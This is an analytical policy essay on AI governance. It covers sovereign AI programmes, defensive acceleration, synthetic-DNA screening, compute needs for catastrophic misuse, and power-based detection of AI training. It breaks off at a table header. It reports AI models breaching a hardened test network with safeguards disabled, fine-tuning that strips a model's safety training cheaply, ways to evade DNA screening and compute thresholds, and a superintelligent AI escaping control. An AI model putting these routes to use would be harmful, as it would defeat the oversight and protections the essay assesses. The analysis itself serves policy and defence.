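UN votes are a poor guide to which countries would accept oversight of their AI. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Aleshin (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, reports that a Russian diplomat said AI must not be a monopoly of select states or companies. But the draft concerned the UN's role in discussing civilian AI for development, and *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) mentions no inspection system in it. The European Union objected that the draft pre-empted a separate UN process,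 and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

### What sovereign AI programmes buy

Many governments have responded by paying for their own AI infrastructure. In 2024, India approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion that included subsidised access to at least 10,000 AI chips. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model they had trained on a national supercomputer. Switzerland owns the supercomputer and controls the model, but the chips came from Nvidia.

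The United States encourages such programmes as long as they use American technology. In New Delhi, Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's own people. He called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country and offered American infrastructure instead: "They build it; it's yours." Several US agencies would help developing countries pay for it. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Helberg proposed "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, as an alternative to controlling every layer of the supply chain.

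How much independence a country gets depends on what it actually buys.

| Purchase | What the country gains | Where it still depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model online | The best performance without a data centre | The provider, or the provider's government, can end access at any time |
| A domestic data centre | Local jurisdiction over the building and the data in it | Foreign chips, replacements and software updates |
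| A copy of an open-weight model | A model that nobody can withdraw | The original developer for better versions, and chips to run it |
| A model trained at home | Control over languages, data and safeguards | Foreign chips, and large sums to keep up with newer models |

These differences mattered during the American shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026, which Rasser describes. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines would have been unaffected. But a government that buys an American-built data centre will still need American permission for future chips if Washington tightens its export rules. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to do so and to put pressure on allies. Their strategy for protecting American independence would increase other countries' dependence on the United States, which those countries are trying to escape.

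These programmes also make global limits harder to enforce. Each new national data centre adds a site for inspectors to watch, and each government that runs its own models can remove the safeguards from them. But large public data centres are hard to hide, and their owners usually want to publicise them.

### Whether limits can bind the strong

The proposals justify the fear of an agreement written by the strongest countries. Under the MIRI draft, every state except the United States and China would at first accept caps on its AI training without having a vote on the rules.

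Even so, the draft's main restriction would fall hardest on those two countries, because their companies train most of the largest models. Barbados has no training runs of that size to give up. Without an agreement, American and Chinese companies can build whatever they like, and a small state has no influence over them. A treaty is one of the few ways weak states can get promises from strong ones, although they have to insist on seats and votes while the strong states still want their signatures.

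To reduce the inequality, participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. These pools would also make inspection easier, because the chips would be in a few large, declared sites where several governments could watch one another. Countries would still depend on Nvidia, and members would have to agree on who got priority. The Tribune's *PM Davis* (2026) reports a similar appeal by the Bahamian prime minister, Philip Davis, who urged Commonwealth leaders in November to protect their digital sovereignty and share technology.

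These countries would be attracted by a bargain that includes technology transfer, which Bangladesh's prime minister requested at the General Assembly. Dodge and Hochberg distrust that bargain most, and they cite "Atoms for Peace" as a warning about where transferred technology can end up. Access to a monitored pool is less risky than handing over chips, because the operator can cut off a user. A country that wants AI on its own terms may not accept being subject to a cutoff.

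Refusing all limits would not protect a country from what others do with AI. The operator in Taiwan attacked organisations in eleven countries, regardless of those countries' AI laws. Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A state with few specialists and poorly protected hospitals has more to fear from such incidents than the countries that produce the models.

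Nigeria's objection therefore applies to some limits much more than others. Shettima listed healthcare, education and farming among the things AI could transform, and a ban on helping people make biological weapons would affect almost none of that. A low cap on training, however, could prevent Nigeria from building a model for its own languages. Even a narrow ban needs diplomats to negotiate it and people to enforce it, which poorer states may struggle to afford. According to EconoTimes, Zambia abstained in November because developing countries had no secured resources to take a meaningful part in the next UN dialogue on AI, in New York in May 2027.

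## The view that defences should replace limits on use

Supporters of the fifth position believe that nobody can police the use of AI once capable models are on private machines. They want instead to make attacks fail, or do little damage, whoever attempts them. This position suits countries that won't accept foreign inspectors, because a government can vaccinate its people, repair its hospitals' software or regulate what its laboratories buy without anyone's permission.

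Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, named this approach. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, describes it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The idea is that people should keep developing technology, but put more effort into the kinds that help them defend themselves than into those that help them do harm. The words "decentralized and democratic" seem to exclude a defence like Bostrom's panopticon, which depends on an authority that watches everyone.

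The programme is broad. A 2024 summit, which ended with the *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024), covered computer security, biological defence, physical resilience and ways to help the public judge what is true. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First has launched a programme for companies that build such defences. The incubator's co-founder, Matt Clifford, co-led the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.

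### The case against restricting models

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models moves the danger somewhere less visible. Users turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or providers in countries with looser rules. Poorer countries also lose one of their few ways to get AI that they control. Gomes compares model weights to the encryption software of the 1990s, which the US government failed to stop from spreading abroad because anybody could copy it.

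Withholding a model's weights doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will survive, either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service for customising models to undo a closed model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

This is a strong argument against trying to recall models that are already public. It is a weaker argument against withholding the next one, because people can't copy weights they never had. Customers who strip the safeguards from a closed model do so on the provider's machines, where the provider can notice and close their accounts. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially for models with extreme capabilities.

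Neither Gomes nor Buterin would rely on defences alone. Gomes wants AI chips that can prove how their owners are using them, under an international body like the nuclear inspectorate. Buterin's post also proposes legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and a mechanism in industrial AI hardware for a global "soft pause", according to a summary by the news site Coinlive.

Defences would add a factor to the formula for Bostrom's argument, in which N × p is the number of attempts a year and 1 − d is the share that the authorities miss. Let s be the share of those missed attempts that still cause a disaster:

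expected disasters a year = N × p × (1 − d) × s

In the earlier example with ten attempts a year, if the authorities stopped none, defences would have to defeat 99.9% of them (s = 0.001) to keep disasters to one a century. Three independent defences would achieve this if each defeated 90% of the attempts that reached it, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Real defences probably aren't fully independent, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one may well get past the next.

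### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Supporters of this position want to control the making of pathogens, because a model can describe a pathogen but somebody still has to make it. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio helped to pay for a trial in which 153 novices did eight weeks of laboratory work, some of them using language models. The models of mid-2025 gave no substantial advantage on the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, though people who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by Sentinel Bio staff for the think tank Institute for Progress, predicts that this will probably be the last such trial to find so little effect.

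Sentinel Bio and its partners compared more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack, such as the sale of pipettes or safety cabinets. They judged synthetic DNA the most promising. Companies build it to order from a digital sequence, and almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. A seller can also learn more about a buyer's plans from a DNA order than from an order for pipettes, because the DNA order includes the sequence.

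Screening has two parts. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of dangerous ones, and the supplier checks that the customer is a real person or organisation with a legitimate reason to buy it. If an order raises concern, the supplier can ask questions, refuse it and inform the police. The software is cheap or free. Customer checks cost more, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer with no loss of accuracy. For comparison, a typical whole-gene order costs $70 to $210.

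Suppliers don't all use the same database, because no government has yet specified in enough detail which sequences are dangerous. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, software developers and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk and hopes that regulators will adopt its standard.

Estimates of how much of the DNA synthesis market is screened differ widely. In *Competitive Compliance* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation reports an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both can be true if the largest companies screen and some of the others screen without disclosing it. The 700 probably include many makers of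 short pieces of DNA, since IFP counts only about 200 suppliers of whole genes.

### What the law requires in 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced a 2024 framework that had let suppliers vouch for their own screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, describes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must:

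- send every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- confirm who their customers are
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners and suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, although NIST's part depends on Congress funding it.

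The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, who carry out an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens (*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*). The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill that two senators from opposing parties introduced in January, would close most of this gap. It would require every company selling to US customers to screen (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). In June, leading DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter calling for such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

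Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the European Union to adopt mandatory screening in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. Britain has published voluntary guidance, and a New Zealand bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule, but some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, belong to an international consortium whose members promise to screen.

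### What tests of the screening have found

A supplier that screens its orders may still miss a dangerous one. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory placed orders that should have raised suspicion. Nearly all the suppliers shipped the material, including most of those in the consortium. Other researchers disputed the method, but IFP says several unpublished studies also found current screening inadequate.

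AI may make detection harder by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles any in the database. Developers have updated their screening software in response. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four updated tools on fragments of redesigned sequences. Two detected them reliably, and the other two improved after a further upgrade. Google DeepMind has also shown that it can hide a watermark in AI-designed proteins (NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*), but this helps only when the attacker's design tool adds one.

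IFP considers low coverage a more urgent problem than AI evasion, but doesn't think every supplier needs to screen. A simplified version of its model shows why. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, and e the share of dangerous orders that their screening catches. If an attacker picks a supplier at random, the chance that the order gets through is a = 1 − c × e. Suppose that after each refusal there is a chance r that the police catch the attacker or the attacker gives up, and that otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventually getting the DNA is then:

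a / (a + r × (1 − a))

The table assumes that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and that half of all refusals end the attempt.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance that the first order gets through | Chance of eventually getting the DNA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

The share of refusals that end the attempt is an invented figure, but it matters a lot. If refusals had no consequences, a patient attacker would always succeed eventually, even if every supplier screened its customers. Reporting suspicious customers is therefore as important as turning them away.

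These figures leave out people who never try because they fear being caught. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected. For the same reason, IFP opposes publishing the names of suppliers that screen. But under the new American policy, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Buyers need such a list to comply, but attackers may use it to avoid suppliers that screen. A law covering every supplier would remove most of this risk within the United States.

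Even at IFP's target of 80% coverage, more than four of the ten yearly attempts in the earlier example would succeed in getting the DNA, so screening alone falls far short of 99.9%. An attacker would still have to turn the DNA into a working pathogen and release it.

### How much surveillance this requires

Screening DNA orders is much less intrusive than monitoring AI use. A supplier already has to read the sequence to make it, and learns nothing about the customer's medical worries, politics or private conversations. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, if any, so nobody has to inspect home computers. It affects only people who buy synthetic DNA, a tiny fraction of those who use AI.

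Some DNA suppliers send orders to an outside service for checking, which could expose trade secrets. SecureDNA, a free checking service, uses encryption to protect customers' data during the check.

Benchtop machines need closer supervision because they make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. The American policy requires a machine to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has approved. A limit on home AI use would need similar monitoring, with software checking every request on a privately owned computer, but the DNA policy applies to one specialised machine rather than a device that billions of people use for everything. It also covers only new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 (2026) quotes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, worries about the many machines already in laboratories, because the policy encourages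 manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it.

### Repairing software before attackers reach it

Cyber defence has no equivalent of the DNA supplier, so defenders try to remove the weaknesses that attackers exploit. A developer whose new model is good at finding software flaws can give software companies access before releasing it to the public. The companies can use it to search their own products for flaws, and AI can also help them write and test the repairs, called patches.

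Even after a defence exists, people are often slow to install it. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Many owners still hadn't installed it two months later, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals.

Publishing a patch can help attackers at first, because they can study it to find the flaw. Suppose a million computers have the flaw, and each week half of those still unpatched install the patch. If attackers need four weeks to build a working attack, about 62,500 computers will still be vulnerable. If AI lets them build it in a day, about 906,000 will still be vulnerable. Automatic updates that reached half the remaining computers every day would cut that to 500,000.

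These numbers are invented, but they show that writing patches faster doesn't help much unless users also install them faster. A hospital can't restart a scanner in the middle of an examination, and some old equipment no longer gets updates. Owners can protect such equipment by disconnecting it from the internet or adding physical limits that software can't override. For example, a water company might fit a pump that can't release a dangerous dose of chemicals.

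Early access also has to reach the right people. If only large American software companies get it, a small firm that supplies hospitals elsewhere may not learn of a flaw until attackers use it. Widening the group would help, but each new member adds to the risk of a leak.

### Whether defences can reach every country

The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet according to IFP, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Screening by DNA suppliers is also uneven. Zakaria and colleagues report that researchers in 15 African countries said in interviews that their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear regulations.

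Supporters answer that large markets can spread the defence without a treaty. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40% of purchases of synthetic DNA. Under a US rule for the whole market, foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep those customers, which could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

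Screening by half of gene suppliers may not be enough. IFP finds that the benefits start to grow quickly once 50 to 60% of suppliers screen, and it wants at least 70 to 80% to do so. The United States, China and the EU together have about 70% of suppliers, and China has the largest share at 33%. Without Chinese participation, the defence would have a serious gap, and the US and Chinese governments already find it hard to share information about suspicious customers. Still, China may find it easier to regulate its DNA companies than to admit American inspectors to its data centres, and BGI and others have already agreed to screen.

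Countries that can't afford their own defences would depend on others to pay for them. There is a practical case for paying. IFP cites a study estimating that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 it spent on mandatory screening. The case for exporting vaccines and secure software also rests on self-interest, but rich countries were slow to share COVID-19 vaccines even though new variants could spread back to them.

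### Attacks that favour the attacker

Defenders have to protect everything that matters, because attackers need to find only one weakness. In biology, attackers can also avoid synthetic DNA altogether. IFP regards collections of live pathogens as a comparably important danger, and Gronvall points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without building it from scratch. A government with its own synthesis machines could ignore the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that oversight isn't keeping up as the technical barriers fall.

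IFP's answer is to treat screening as a way to gain time for vaccines, treatments and protective equipment. These protect people regardless of who made the pathogen or whether it evolved naturally. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) adds that AI can strengthen defences, and calls for giving this at least as much attention as the threats. AI can already help researchers design a vaccine within days, but trials, manufacturing and persuading people to get vaccinated still take much longer.

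Gaining time helps only if somebody uses it to build the defences. By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, and nobody works full-time on benchtop machines. Sentinel Bio funds projects in this field, so it has an interest in saying the field needs more people, but the number is very small for a defence that is supposed to make policing AI use unnecessary.

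Other harms involve no material that a supplier could refuse to sell. A cyberattack is only software until it damages something. Propaganda and fraud work by persuading people. A superintelligent AI that escaped human control might find attacks that no defender had prepared for, and superintelligence was among Buterin's main concerns when he first proposed defensive acceleration. The soft pause he later added would have to cover industrial AI hardware worldwide, including in countries that had refused outside control of their chips.

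## How much computing does a catastrophic use need?

The five positions disagree partly because nobody knows how much computing a catastrophic use of AI would take. Supervising large sites could prevent a use that takes thousands of chips, but only content monitoring or good defences could prevent one that takes a single machine in a private flat. The amount also affects N, the number of capable people in the formula for Bostrom's argument, because far more people can get one machine than can get a thousand.

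### Training a model and running it

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's top speed, since chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. The run takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 7,900 chip-years

A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in about 29 days. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, estimates that a cluster that size costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

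Running the finished model takes far less. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations for every weight the model uses to produce it. Many large models use only some of their weights, or parameters, for any one token, and engineers call these the active parameters. With 100 billion of them, writing 10 million tokens, enough for about 75 books, takes:

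2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 83 minutes on one chip at the same rate

Training took 50 million times as many operations as writing the text. Writing would take longer than the number of operations suggests, because the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory for each token. If they fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3 terabytes a second, the chip generates about 30 tokens a second and the job takes nearly four days. Providers avoid much of this delay by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. Somebody running many AI agents could do the same.

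Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes. Holding them would take the memory of 18 H100s, slightly more than the 16 at which the MIRI draft would require registration. Newer chips hold more, and a user who accepts slower output could keep part of the model in slower, cheaper memory. But running the best open-weight models at a useful speed still takes equipment that few individuals own.

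### What a break-in costs

Some of the best evidence on hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems without being told how. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

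*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so outsiders can't convert these tokens into operations. If GPT-6.2 Astra had 100 billion active parameters, a median run would take about ten hours on one chip at the rate above. With a trillion, it would take about 100 chip-hours, or 13 hours on an eight-chip server. The price also suggests that a run used little computing, unless OpenAI was selling the service far below cost.

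The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One of the Windows protections was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models better access than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. However, Zorz reports that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results.

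A break-in at one company is not a catastrophe, and attacks on the best-protected targets may be much harder. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes its own tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". These tests show that a serious break-in can take very little computing, but not that a catastrophic one can.

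### What biological advice costs

Computing is even less of a constraint on biological advice. By December 2025, models were outperforming PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such help needs relatively little text. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would take 50 seconds on one chip under the assumptions above, or about an hour at the slower rate of 30 tokens a second.

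Good advice doesn't guarantee successful laboratory work, though. In the trial that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, models from mid-2025 gave novices no substantial advantage on the full set of tasks. That trial is better evidence about the danger than a comparison of written answers, because it measured what people managed to do. An attacker also needs equipment, practice and DNA from a supplier that may screen the order. But a data-centre inspector would find no evidence of any of these obstacles. Both results also come from models that are now at least a year old.

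### How far behind the freely available models are

The danger from private machines depends on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

| Model compared with the best closed models | What researchers measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General ability, on Epoch AI's index | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026 | Separate hacking tasks, by AISI | 4 months |
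| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks, by AISI | Just under 7 months |
| Models that fit on one gaming card, August 2025 | General ability, by Epoch AI | 6 to 12 months |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the general gap has widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at about three months. But the hacking gap has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

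One number can't describe the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that three months later, Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

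Kimi K3 was therefore about three months behind in succeeding once, and further behind in succeeding reliably. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, because the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that closed models keep a clear advantage in long operations, where a model has to adapt after setbacks.

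An attacker who can keep trying can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. With a 10% chance of success each time, 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 20 attempts at that price would cost $920. The simulation had no penalty for setting off alarms, but in a real network each failure might alert the defenders.

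OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar hacking ability would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability.

### What fits on a home computer

Most leading open-weight models are too large for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers often optimise small models for particular tests, so the lag may be longer in real work.

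According to *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of personal AI on personal devices, a $599 graphics card or a $999 Mac Mini could run models with up to about 9 billion parameters in April 2026. A $1,999 machine with much more memory could run a model with 26 billion, which is still about a hundredth of Kimi K3's size.

But smaller models are improving quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on Apple's most expensive laptop, whose memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on one index rose from 10 to 47. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 47 doesn't necessarily mean 4.7 times the ability of a score of 10.

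Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one gaming card in roughly 18 months. Osman works for a company that promotes local AI and may be optimistic about it. GLM-5.2 was already four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, so even on this forecast, home machines trail those models by about two years.

Restrictions on chips don't cover this route. *Small models, big threats* (2026) notes that the United States restricts exports of many high-performance data-centre chips but none of the MacBook chips the paper examined, even though those chips can run many advanced models.

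### Why nobody can recall published weights

TechInformed confirms that Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3, so nobody could shut the model down as the US government shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026. The weights are files that would fit on one large hard drive. A court could order Moonshot to stop distributing them and websites to remove them, but it couldn't find the copies on private drives.

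The developer also loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or fix weak safeguards. AISI describes these losses as permanent. People also publish altered versions, which makes a recall even harder. Gomes reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that users were increasingly sharing modified versions of existing ones.

A published model can become more capable after release. Ansari notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent when somebody connects it to tools and gives it a lasting memory. A safety test on the day of release may therefore underestimate what people will do with the same weights a year later.

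### Why compute thresholds wear out

Better algorithms keep weakening any fixed limit on training. *Sovereign by necessity* says they halve the computing needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months, which is close to the yearly threefold fall that Scher and colleagues cite. If a model took C₀ operations to train, a developer starting t months later could match it with:

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

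The table applies this to a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations to train. The last column uses 16 chips, the registration threshold in the MIRI draft. The times in that column are about two and a half times longer than those from Scher and colleagues' estimate, because they are based on the slower, more realistic speed used above.

| Years later | Operations needed | Chip-years | Time on 16 chips |
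|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 495 years |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 990 | 62 years |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 124 | 8 years |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 15 | 1 year |
| 8 | 2.4 × 10²² | 2 | 6 weeks |

On this trend, a developer could match the original model with less computing than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 27 months, and with less than the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ after about 53 months. Nobody knows whether the trend will last eight years. The table also leaves out improvements in chips, which would shorten these times.

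*Sovereign by necessity* cites an estimate that the cost of leading developers' final training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A fixed threshold can therefore keep covering these developers' newest models while missing later models that match the leading ones of a few years earlier.

The EU's training-compute threshold covers OpenAI's GPT-4 but not Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a stronger model. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and scores 148.

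GPT-5 scores 150, within the margin of error of Kimi K2.5's result, but took an estimated 11 times as much computing, though that estimate is speculative. GPT-5 came out less than six months before Kimi K2.5, and the trend in algorithms would account for a factor of less than two over that time. A later developer can also train a model partly on the answers of existing models, which reduces the computing that would count toward a threshold.

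Gomes points out that under EU guidelines, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to count as a significant change. Ansari lists other ways to stay under a threshold, such as building on existing models.

Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would extend the rules to smaller companies and more university laboratories. Ansari still finds thresholds useful as a first filter for models that might be dangerous. Regulators would then have to test what those models can do.

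### Why large sites may still matter

One break-in may need little computing, but a thousand at once would need much more. If each takes ten chip-hours, as in the estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker with 16 chips could carry out a thousand in about 26 days. Finishing them all within 15.4 hours would take about 660 chips, and probably several times that number in practice.

A hacking campaign that caused mass death would probably have to hit many targets quickly, because once the first hospitals or power companies report an attack, others can disconnect their systems and repair the flaw. An attacker who rented enough chips for this would leave records with a provider. Stolen accounts or hacked computers would make the attacker harder to identify, but the provider could still notice the unusual workload. Supervising large computing sites is more useful against this kind of attack than against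 a lone person asking a model about viruses.

Computing for large teams of agents is also scarce. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The hacker in Taiwan was already short of computing power with twelve agents. This obstacle will shrink if prices keep falling. Gomes cites estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

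AISI points out that the months before an open-weight model catches up also give defenders time to prepare. If training limits or closer control of new weights extended that period from six months to two years, a hospital would have four times as long to replace vulnerable equipment. That would help even though the limits would eventually fail.

### What measurement would settle the question

Researchers could run the same dangerous task with different amounts of computing. They could remove the safeguards from the best open-weight models and have them attack a secure test network, with defenders on duty, from a gaming computer, then 16 chips, then a large cluster. Supervising large sites would cover this kind of attack if the models succeeded only with the cluster, but not if they did nearly as well on the gaming computer.

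The researchers would need many runs at each size. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but even that result is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Companies that supply closed models for such tests should also report the operations and memory each run used, because outsiders can't work these out from token counts or prices.

For biology, the comparison should involve people. Researchers could randomly assign novices to use only the internet, a model on a home computer, or the best closed model, and give them harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. If the home model helped as much as the closed one, watching data centres would do little to limit biological misuse. If neither model helped, laboratory skill would still be the main obstacle. The group with the home model matters most here because its results would show what people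 can do without a provider.

No experiment can safely reproduce a whole catastrophe, so researchers would have to judge how well success at these tasks predicts success at a real attack. They may also need to keep some results secret. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so researchers would have to repeat the tests whenever a much better open-weight model appeared.

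## Can compliance be checked without reading what people do?

Inspectors would want to check what chips are doing without reading anybody's conversations. In 2026, several groups of researchers found that they could usually tell whether a chip was training a model or running one by measuring its electricity use. The measurements weren't designed to show what anyone was asking the model, so they would help enforce a limit on training much more than a limit on use.

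### What a chip's electricity use reveals

To train a model, a chip repeatedly runs data through it, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and updates the weights. Inference needs only the first step. During the update, the chip mostly waits for memory, so its power use dips briefly. This dip is one of the clearest signs of training.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cables that power a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 open-weight models, or did one of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. They fitted a classifier to distinguish training a model, running one, and doing unrelated work.

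In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters that Nvidia chips already keep, including power, temperature and memory use, so they needed no probe. They took readings once a second on nine types of chip.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers how to detect training with a single power meter for a whole site. In a large training run, the chips all pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, and the researchers tracked it using a method borrowed from sonar. They had no readings from a real site, so they used simulated ones.

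| Study | Signal | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
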